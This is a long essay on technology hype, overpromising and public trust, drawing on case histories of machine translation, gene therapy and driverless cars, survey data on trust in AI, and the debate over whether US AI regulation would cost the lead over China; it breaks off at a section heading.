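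As with machine translation, the cut was a response to a broken promise. American AI also lost funding in the 1970s, but disappointment was only one reason. A 1969 law restricted the Defense Department to research directly connected to military needs, and DARPA gradually moved from basic research towards applications. The National Research Council credits the Stanford Research Institute's robot, Shakey, with lasting advances in planning and machine vision. The project still drew heavy criticism because its funder had changed what it expected, so researchers can disappoint a sponsor even when they have broken no promise.

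Lighthill was right about the methods of his time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It used far faster chips and better ways of deciding which moves to ignore.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working copy of a gene into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus. The first approved trial began in 1990. By 1995 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending about $200 million a year on the field, and its director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel of experts to assess it. The panel, led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky, reported in December 1995 that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients. It criticised researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" their results, which had led people to think the field was further along than it was.

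The panel recommended more basic research and better-designed trials. It proposed no penalty for overselling, and no agency imposed one. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve or reject individual trials and left that decision to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a treatment meant for babies with the severe form. Researchers gave him a very large dose of a modified cold virus. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

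FDA investigators found that his ammonia level had exceeded the trial's own limit. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. James Wilson, who ran the institute responsible, had founded a company that stood to profit from its work. In January 2000 the FDA halted the institute's trials. NIH then checked other trials that used the same kind of virus and found researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. In March the two agencies announced closer monitoring and regular meetings at which researchers would share safety data. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each paid the government about half a million dollars to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with patients.

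Expert criticism of overselling had led to advice, while a death led to suspensions and new rules within six months. The government was responding both to the harm and to the researchers' failure to disclose what they knew. We can't tell from this case how much each mattered, because nobody would have looked for the missing reports without the death.

Overselling may also have contributed to the harm. Gelsinger's father later said that a doctor had told the family the treatment had already helped another patient. Overpromises can do more harm to volunteers in medical trials than to investors, who lose money, because volunteers may be deciding whether to risk their lives.

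Gene therapy recovered slowly. In December 2017 the FDA approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. Wilson's laboratory had moved on to a gentler family of viruses, and doctors now treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants with one that the laboratory discovered. This fits van Lente and colleagues' conclusion about different levels of expectation, since researchers could lose faith in one virus without giving up on the field.

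### Driverless cars

In the mid-2010s, car and technology companies competed to announce when they would put driverless cars on the road.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would experience driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo began giving selected residents of Phoenix rides in 2017, usually with a safety driver |
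| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | The developer that Ford had backed closed in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |

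Regulators did not penalise any of these companies for missing its date, but investors and parent companies responded. Ford, for example, wrote off $2.7 billion when it gave up on its developer.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department says they showed it video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that the staff had tried to play the whole video over a bad internet connection, and had not mentioned the dragging because they wanted the video to "speak for itself".

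On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt, the department had only asked the company to halve its fleet. The harsher response in October might mean that officials cared most about the missing video, but the pedestrian's injuries were also much worse than the passenger's. In November 2024, in a case brought by federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. The next month General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its taxi service.

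Waymo kept its permits and expanded. It now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The service works, but its scale is far short of what Zimmer had in mind, since Lyft alone provided about 16 million rides a week in 2024.

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The company chose the comparison, but over that distance the difference is far too large to be luck. The same can't yet be said of deaths. American roads see roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only three or four over the same distance:

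270 million × 1.25 ÷ 100 million ≈ 3.4.

An average can also hide a rare fault. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The state therefore acted on the cars' behavior before it caused harm, and limited the ban to freeways, where the behavior had occurred. Waymo paused its freeway rides across the country but kept driving on city streets.

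California could punish Cruise without punishing Waymo because each company holds its own permits. The sponsors of machine translation research could cut only a shared budget, so careful researchers lost their funding along with those who had made the promises.

### Reasoning from these cases to AI

Machine translation, gene therapy and driverless cars are famous because they went wrong in public. The Economist points out that cloud computing spread in more or less a straight line, without euphoria or a bust, and few people write histories of that. Anyone who collects cases of hype will therefore overcount failures. Mullany worried about the opposite mistake, that people surrounded by successful technologies forget the failed ones. Both biases are real, so a fair count has to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Gartner's old charts come close to such a list, although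 its analysts left out some important technologies.

Even an accurate count would give only a starting point for a forecast, because AI is funded differently in 2026 than it was in 1973. AI research in 1973 depended on a few public bodies, and the Lighthill report was enough to persuade the most important one in Britain to cut its funding. AI companies now have customers, and no committee's report could end that income. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to end the year with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year, about a thousand times what the American government spent on machine translation in the whole decade before ALPAC (though a dollar bought much more then). University groups and public research programmes are more exposed, because many still depend on one or two sponsors, as the Edinburgh roboticists did.

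Outsiders can also check much more of what AI does. The important new theorem that Simon and Newell predicted had certainly arrived by May 2026, with the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. In 1973 critics could fairly say that AI worked only on toy problems, but today they have to name a particular missing ability or argue that AI's abilities aren't worth what they cost.

That second argument is still open, and some popular evidence doesn't help settle it. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Behind Technological Hype?* argues that patents, scientific papers, share prices and venture capital are all poor indicators of innovation. They mostly reflect what people expect, so using them to justify expectations is circular. Revenue is better evidence because customers are paying for something they can use now, though a company with high revenue can still lose money.

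Changes in mood are also a poor guide to a technology's future. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". The same month, The Economist reported that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. Both were accurate enough about that summer, but anyone who concluded that the technology was stalling would have been wrong, because its abilities grew enormously over the next two years. Promoters who cite the hype cycle during a slump to argue that recovery must follow have no better grounds, since The Economist estimated that most technologies that enter the cycle's trough stay there.

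A technology can also succeed while its investors lose. Victorian railway shares crashed, but the companies used investors' money to build a network across Britain. After the market fell in 2000, 135 large internet companies failed. Telecoms companies had laid fibre partly because they believed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and that fibre became part of today's internet. General Motors lost billions on Cruise while Waymo's passengers were getting used to driverless taxis. A collapse in AI companies' share prices would therefore be weak evidence that AI doesn't work, and officials who relaxed safety rules in response could be making a serious mistake. Likewise, an AI system that works very well doesn't prove that the people who funded it paid a sensible price.

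ALPAC's distinction between a method and a goal still applies. People can test a claim that current systems can't do something, though the claim may be out of date within months. Claiming that machines will never do it requires a reason that holds for every method, including those nobody has invented.

The cases also suggest that governments rarely punish an overpromise by itself. They may withdraw their own money, as the sponsors of machine translation did. But the FDA and California stopped people only after someone had been hurt or a machine had behaved dangerously, and evidence that those responsible had withheld information made things worse for them. This is a small sample, and both regulators could point to a specific event. If an AI system gave slightly bad advice to millions of people, there might be no such event to investigate, and the company's overpromise about the system's accuracy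 could go unchallenged for years.

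## Whether overpromising lowers public trust

Regulators rarely punish an overpromise by itself, but the public might, by withdrawing its trust. Many people worry that this would hurt careful companies along with careless ones. It would happen only if people noticed that a promise had failed, blamed whoever made it, and extended their distrust to other AI companies, the technology or the officials who oversee it. The process can stop at any of these steps. For example, people who never heard about Apple's new Siri wouldn't notice that it was late, and those who waited two years for it may conclude only that Apple is bad at AI.

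Even if some people go all the way, the effect on a whole country may be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of adults hear about a broken promise, half of them blame the company, and 30% of those begin to distrust AI companies in general. That makes

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6%

of adults. If only a third of them trusted AI companies in the first place, trust falls by 2 percentage points. Two national surveys of 5,000 people each can't reliably detect so small a change. A survey that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that a scandal did no harm, and a fall of ten points probably has some larger cause.

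### An experiment on false claims to use AI

Elsayed (2026) argues in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* that AI washing destroys trust when people discover it. Elsayed bases the argument on a comparison with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how little they harm the environment.

In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In every version of the story, the customer falls ill, the insurance covers less than expected, and the customer then learns whether the company really used AI to calculate the coverage. Participants rated the company and their likelihood of renewing, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

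| What the company said | What it did | Attitude to the company | Likelihood of renewing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It uses AI | Used AI | 2.49 | 2.04 |
| It uses AI | Did not use AI | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| It does not use AI | Used AI | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| It does not use AI | Did not use AI | 3.39 | 3.06 |

A company that falsely claimed to use AI did no worse than one that truthfully claimed to use it. The differences were 0.04 standard deviations in attitude and 0.13 in willingness to renew, and neither was statistically significant. A company that secretly used AI did much worse, scoring 0.97 standard deviations lower on attitude and 0.78 lower on renewal than one that truthfully said it used none. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that customers have come to expect companies to boast about AI but find it suspicious when a company hides that it uses it.

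The apparent penalty for boasting depends heavily on the comparison, though. Neither company in the last row used AI, and the boastful one scored almost a full point (about 0.7 standard deviations) lower on attitude than the honest one. But the company that truthfully said it used AI scored just as low, so participants may simply have disliked the idea of AI in health insurance.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Everyone had just read about a disappointing insurer, so the ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale. With about 100 people in each group, boasting could have lowered attitudes by up to roughly 0.4 points without the researchers detecting it.

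The false claim was also only about whether the insurer used AI, not about what the AI could do. A customer who pays for a feature that never arrives has a more direct complaint. Participants learned the truth from the researchers, whereas real customers might never find out. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla measured what people thought of the insurer, not whether they went on to distrust other companies, AI or regulators.

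### Does caution cost trust?

Experiments with news stories suggest that cautious statements reduce trust only a little and may even increase it. This matters for a company that might accept that boasting is risky but fear that caution would make it look weak. Jakob Jensen (2008), in *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, had 601 people read news stories about cancer studies. They rated both the scientists and the journalists as more trustworthy when the stories mentioned the studies' limitations, particularly if the scientists who had done the work pointed them out. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure barely reduced trust in it, while saying vaguely that the figure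 was uncertain reduced trust somewhat more.

These readers judged a claim when they first saw it. To find out how a broken promise affects trust, researchers would also have to show some of them later that the claim had failed.

### What surveys ask people to trust

Surveys on "trust in AI" cover at least three things: whether AI systems are reliable, whether companies will behave responsibly, and whether the government can regulate them. Someone may rely on a chatbot's answers while believing that its maker will misuse their data and that the government won't stop it.

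Several large surveys have asked some of these questions more than once. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans each year about businesses' use of AI, most recently in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The public relations company Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran the largest study, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects results from other pollsters, including Ipsos, which surveyed people in 30 countries.

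| Survey | Whom or what people trust, and to do what | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edelman, October 2025 | AI itself | 32% in the US, 36% in the UK, 39% in Germany, 67% in Brazil, 87% in China |
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2024–25 | AI systems | 46% willing to trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or no confidence, the same as in 2024 |
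| Gallup, US, 2026 | Businesses to use AI responsibly | 27%, down from 31% in 2025 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | The US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had little or no confidence, up from 62% in 2024 |
| Ipsos, 30 countries, 2025 | One's own government to regulate AI responsibly | 54% overall, 31% in the US |

These figures show no general collapse in trust. Trust in AI itself rose in all five of Edelman's countries between November 2023 and October 2025, by between 2 points in the United States (less than the margin of error) and 14 in Brazil. Trust in the companies has fallen by some measures. Earlier Edelman figures, reported by Fudzilla, show trust in AI companies falling from 50% to 35% in the United States over the five years to 2024. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies worldwide fell another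 3 points going into 2026, but that trust in almost every kind of institution fell at the same time. Because that decline also affected schools and hospitals, AI companies' promises can't be its main cause.

Small differences in wording produce large differences in survey results. In spring 2025, an Ipsos survey found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", while a Pew survey found that 44% trusted it to do so "effectively". In February 2026, when Pew offered a scale of answers, only 25% had at least "some" confidence. Plotting these three figures on one graph would show a rise and then a sharp fall in trust that may not have happened.

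Gallup's results also count against a simple link between overpromises and distrust. Google published its staged Gemini video in December 2023, Apple postponed the new Siri in March 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 scores caused an outcry that April. Yet Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Trust might have risen further without these episodes. Many respondents may also not have had Apple or Meta in mind, since "businesses" includes every bank and supermarket that uses AI.

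Trust in government regulation seems to depend heavily on who is in government. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Opinions of companies had also split along party lines, although both groups had heard much the same promises from the same companies. Republicans had become more confident in the companies and Democrats less, which left overall confidence unchanged.

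### Does distrust lead people to want regulation?

Even if overpromising lowers trust in companies, that may not lead people to demand stricter rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who trusted technology companies were neither more nor less likely than others to say that AI requires regulation, and trust in government made no clear difference either. People who thought AI was risky were more likely to want regulation.

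They also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals' features varied at random, so they could work out how much each one mattered. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable.

An earlier survey of 1,099 Americans, which *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses, did find a link with trust. People who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The two results may differ because agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is much easier than agreeing to a ban. (They also show why it is a mistake to add trust in companies and trust in government together, since they can pull in opposite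 directions.)

If Lundgren and Tallberg are right, support for regulation may change little when a company is caught exaggerating its product's usefulness, but much more when a company convinces people its product is dangerous, whether or not they trust the company.

Talk of a race with China could also affect support for rules. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 experiment in which some Americans read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. This barely changed their views. Others read a warning from Elon Musk that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, which lowered by 27% their agreement that the country should invest more in military AI. A similar warning quoting Stephen Hawking had little effect, so the result may have depended on the wording or the speaker.

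The experiment covered military investment and cooperation with China, not rules for AI companies, and no newer experiment appears to have tested whether race messages change support for such rules. But many Americans have accepted at least part of the race story. In June 2026, those who named one country as more advanced in AI chose China over the United States by three to one (Pew Research Center, 2026), although the strongest public models were American.

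### Why people use what they don't trust

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though it changed the question slightly. This growth would be hard to explain if distrust kept people away.

The simplest explanation is that people can use an answer without trusting it, as long as they can check it. Suppose that a chatbot saves someone 10 minutes when it is right, that checking takes 2 minutes, and that p is the chance that the answer is right. Someone who always checks gains on average if

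10 × p > 2,

so the chatbot is worth using even if it is right only a quarter of the time. Now suppose that the question is about a dose of medicine, that the person can't check the answer, and that a mistake would do as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes. It then makes sense to rely on the chatbot only if

10 × p > 1,000 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be above 99%. Someone who thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time should use it for the first kind of question and not the second, and can honestly tell a pollster that they don't trust it.

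Many people seem to use AI without trusting it much. According to AI Directory (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll found that 51% of Americans use AI for research, while 76% trust the information it gives them only some of the time or hardly ever. These percentages add up to 127, so at least 27% of Americans must be in both groups.

Some people use AI because it is hard to avoid. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which they may never have asked for. Edelman found that 67% of Americans who distrust AI felt it was being forced on them, as did 48% of those who trust it.

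The gap between use and trust also exists mostly in rich countries. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% of employees regularly use AI at work, and trust is similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half use it regularly and 40% to 48% trust it. OpenAI's users live all over the world, so comparing their number with American opinion polls exaggerates the gap.

Using AI may itself create trust. In the four countries for which Edelman had enough data, people whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas were 36 to 45 points more likely to trust it than people it hadn't helped. But people who already trusted AI may also have tried harder to benefit from it.

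### Jobs, privacy and believing the claims

63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly. If people distrusted AI companies mainly because the technology had disappointed them, we might expect more complaints about slow progress. Some of the 63% may mean that companies are releasing products before they work properly, but most of the other evidence also suggests that people worry more about AI's effects than its failures.

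Fear for jobs may well be lowering trust in AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, and over the same year their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. The timing doesn't prove that one change caused the other. Still, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and exaggerated test scores have probably affected few of them as directly.

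People also worry about privacy. Pew found that 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who don't use chatbots why, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Overpromising may have contributed to the doubts about accuracy, but so may chatbots' mistakes.

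Bad experiences seem to explain only a little of the opposition to generative AI. Among people who use it but reject its growing use, 18% told Edelman they had had a very bad experience with it, compared with 8% of those who embrace its growing use.

Hype could still contribute to distrust, because people may believe it. When a chief executive tells investors that AI will soon do most office work, office workers hear it too. If they believe the forecast, they have a good reason to dislike the company, and evidence that the forecast was accurate would strengthen that dislike.

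However, people don't believe everything they hear about AI. In Gallup's survey, Americans still rated AI as worse than people at every task repeated from the 2023 survey, from driving to giving medical advice. People can believe this and still fear for their jobs, since an employer may replace someone with a machine that is worse but cheaper.

When Edelman asked Americans whom they trusted to tell the truth about generative AI, 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers, but only 27% trusted chief executives. This could mean that people blame executives for hype without blaming the whole field, but they may also have distrusted executives before the hype began.

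### Trusting too much

Hype can also do harm when people keep believing it. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% said they relied on AI's output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how serious the mistakes were or how many mistakes people would have made without AI. Still, when so many people rely on AI without checking it, too little trust is unlikely to be the only problem.

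Relying too much on AI can make people more likely to get things wrong. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who worked without it. Current models are far better, but that may lead people to check them less often, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

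Trust is well calibrated when people expect a system to be right about as often as it is. Suppose an AI system answers 80% of a lawyer's questions correctly, but he has heard that it is right 95% of the time. He will check too few of its answers. A news story about its mistakes might reduce his estimate to 80%. A survey would record this as a loss of trust, although his clients would be better off. If the story convinced him that the system was useless, he would waste time doing work that it could have done well.

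The public expects less from AI than experts do in some areas and more in others. In forecasts that Stanford HAI reports, the public expected AI to assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while experts expected 18%. The public also usually expected slower progress when the two groups disagreed about AI's capabilities. But it gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics, by 2030.

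### When people stop listening to warnings

AI companies and their critics could lose the public's trust by repeatedly predicting benefits or disasters that don't arrive. People might then ignore them even when they are right, as the neighbours did with the boy who cried wolf.

Ignoring such a speaker can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that a new AI model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, and that a company warns the public about 90% of its dangerous models and 20% of its safe ones. The chance that a given warning is true is then

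(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%.

Four out of five warnings are false, but people should still take precautions that cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent, because these are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the company starts to warn about 60% of its safe models, the chance that a warning is true falls to about 7%, and people should then ignore all its warnings, including the true ones.

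Tornado warnings provide some evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different records of false alarms. It estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But people learn within an hour or so whether a tornado has hit them. A prediction that AI will transform the economy or escape human control may stay unresolved for years, so listeners have much less of a record to judge by.

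A warning can also look false because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have failed at the start of 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that there had never been a problem. If an AI model finds software flaws and companies fix them before criminals can use them, the public may likewise decide that the model's developer exaggerated the danger.

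OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, or at least a very early one. Sceptics dismissed Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview as marketing, but the organisations that most needed the warning seem to have acted on it anyway, because Anthropic gave them the model and they could see for themselves what it did.

A speaker with a poor record can still be believed if others can check the claim. OpenAI's false announcement about Erdős problems counted against it when it later announced a real proof, but mathematicians could read the proof. Past false alarms matter more when a company warns about a model that it won't let outsiders examine, because outsiders then have little besides the company's reputation by which to judge the warning.

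## The argument that regulation would lose the race

A government that doesn't trust what AI companies say about their models could pass a law that makes them prove it. A common objection in Washington is that such laws would help China. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China are in a race for a decisive prize.
2. China is close behind.
3. Regulation would slow American companies enough to cost them the lead.
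4. China will not accept comparable limits.
5. The United States should therefore not regulate AI.

People dispute whether there is such a race and how much a lead of a few months matters. Someone who believes that the race is real and that a short lead matters still has to show that regulation would slow companies enough to make a difference and that China would refuse similar limits.

The conclusion is also too broad, because the premises count only against rules that slow companies down. A law that made companies guard their models' weights better might even protect the American lead by making the models harder for rivals to steal.

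### What its advocates say

In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). At the hearing Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called American dominance in technology "a national security imperative".

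The argument is most persuasive when it accepts that AI is dangerous. If some country will build very powerful AI anyway, stopping American companies only changes who controls it. Dario Amodei told senators in 2023 that a pause would hand AI's power to adversaries "who do not share our values". He also wanted safety rules, so a person can oppose a pause for this reason and still support some regulation.

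Advocates also worry about small companies. Suppose tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year would barely notice, but one that spends $40 million would lose half its budget. Legislators can avoid this by regulating only the largest developers.

People who want to win the race can still support some work on safety. According to Just Security, some safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the Action Plan's recommendations.

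### Would regulation slow companies enough to matter?

A rule can delay a product without slowing research. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and officials review each new American model for 30 days before its release. The lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because companies can develop the next model while they wait. If the race is for military advantage, the delay may matter even less, since the government can use a model before the public does.

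A rule that slows research is more serious. If research becomes 5% slower while China keeps up the old American pace, the lead in months after t months is

6 − 0.05 × t,

which reaches zero after ten years. If research becomes 20% slower, the lead lasts only two and a half years. (If Chinese companies mostly copy American models, slower American research would slow them too.)

A rule can be worthwhile even if it reduces the lead. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of winning the race by 5 percentage points, and a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing. The rule is then worth having if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. If the two outcomes were equally bad, it would have to lower that chance by more than 5 points.

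Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that good regulation can speed companies up. For example, Britain's financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision in a "sandbox". The sandbox brought products to market 40% faster than the regulator's usual procedure, and companies that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

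But the 40% figure compares a fast regulator with a slow one, not with no regulation. The investment figure is probably high largely because promising companies are more likely to enter the sandbox and finish the tests. Another study that Abiri cites found that funding rose by only 15%.

After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992, the median review time also fell, from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This supports Abiri's point that regulators with enough resources and clear deadlines can work much faster, but a 9.9-month wait would still be longer than the American lead in AI.

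Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. Abiri supports a point about AI regulation with a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission vehicle rules with starting the electric car revolution. Those rules required carmakers to develop a specific kind of technology, so a similar rule for AI might speed up safety research without speeding up work on the abilities that countries are racing to develop.

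Regulation can be expensive. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. Europe's privacy law was also costly. But the legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to other causes, such as shallow capital markets and restrictive immigration policy.

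These cases suggest that a rule's design matters a great deal. None of them shows how much a safety rule would slow research at a leading AI company, and the argument depends on the size of that slowdown.

### China's own rules

In January 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, wrote that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" But China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force since August 2023.

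Under these rules, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

The final Chinese rules were milder than the draft because officials dropped a plan to license every service in advance and an unrealistic requirement that AI output be accurate. Abiri uses the rules to show that Beijing relaxes regulation to compete and that Chinese AI is not a "wild west". Both can be true, since the government is strict about what chatbots may tell the public but wants companies to develop them quickly.

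China therefore accepts delays for the sake of political control. This disproves the claim that its companies face no regulation, but it is weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous abilities. Rules for public chatbots don't necessarily stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use.

Opponents of regulation also cite China as a country that regulates too much. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if the White House vets models before release, the US government could come to resemble China's, which can veto any AI product its citizens might use. That warning is inconsistent with the argument that Chinese companies are free of regulation.

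Neither government has shown much enthusiasm for binding international limits. China supports general principles but opposes any framework that might hold back its progress. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at a summit in India in February 2026, spoke in favour of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Each government can cite the other's reluctance to justify its own. A specific offer of equal limits, with a way to check that both sides obeyed them, would be a much better test of what China would accept.

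### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped short passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with American values.

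Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. Two months later the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included "curing cancer" in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses". People who repeated claims about internet traffic in the 1990s dropped the qualifications in much the same way.

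Leach shows how the beliefs spread, but doesn't show that they turned senators against regulation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the senators that AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but he had also signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, but he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced models.

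Companies' later conduct is better evidence for the critics. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of the industry, points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but that OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 fifteen months later. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required the largest developers to document and review the safety of their most advanced models. A company can consistently want a federal law and oppose a state one. But in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for a "voluntary partnership" and complained that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership, which is harder to reconcile with Altman's 2023 testimony.

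### Who gains?

AI companies save money if the argument succeeds, and some of their leaders have political influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Technology companies have also cited competition with China to oppose policies that had little to do with AI. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Google was preparing to argue in an antitrust case that a break-up would harm national security. The companies may have been right, but their use of the same argument against both break-ups and AI regulation suggests that the dangers of an AI race aren't their only reason for making it.

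Other people gain from regulation. Auditors would get customers, and large companies might welcome a licence that smaller rivals couldn't afford. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a product could extract concessions from its maker. Groups that campaign against AI companies may attract more donations when the public is alarmed. We therefore can't settle the argument by asking who has an interest in it.

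### Attempts to override state laws

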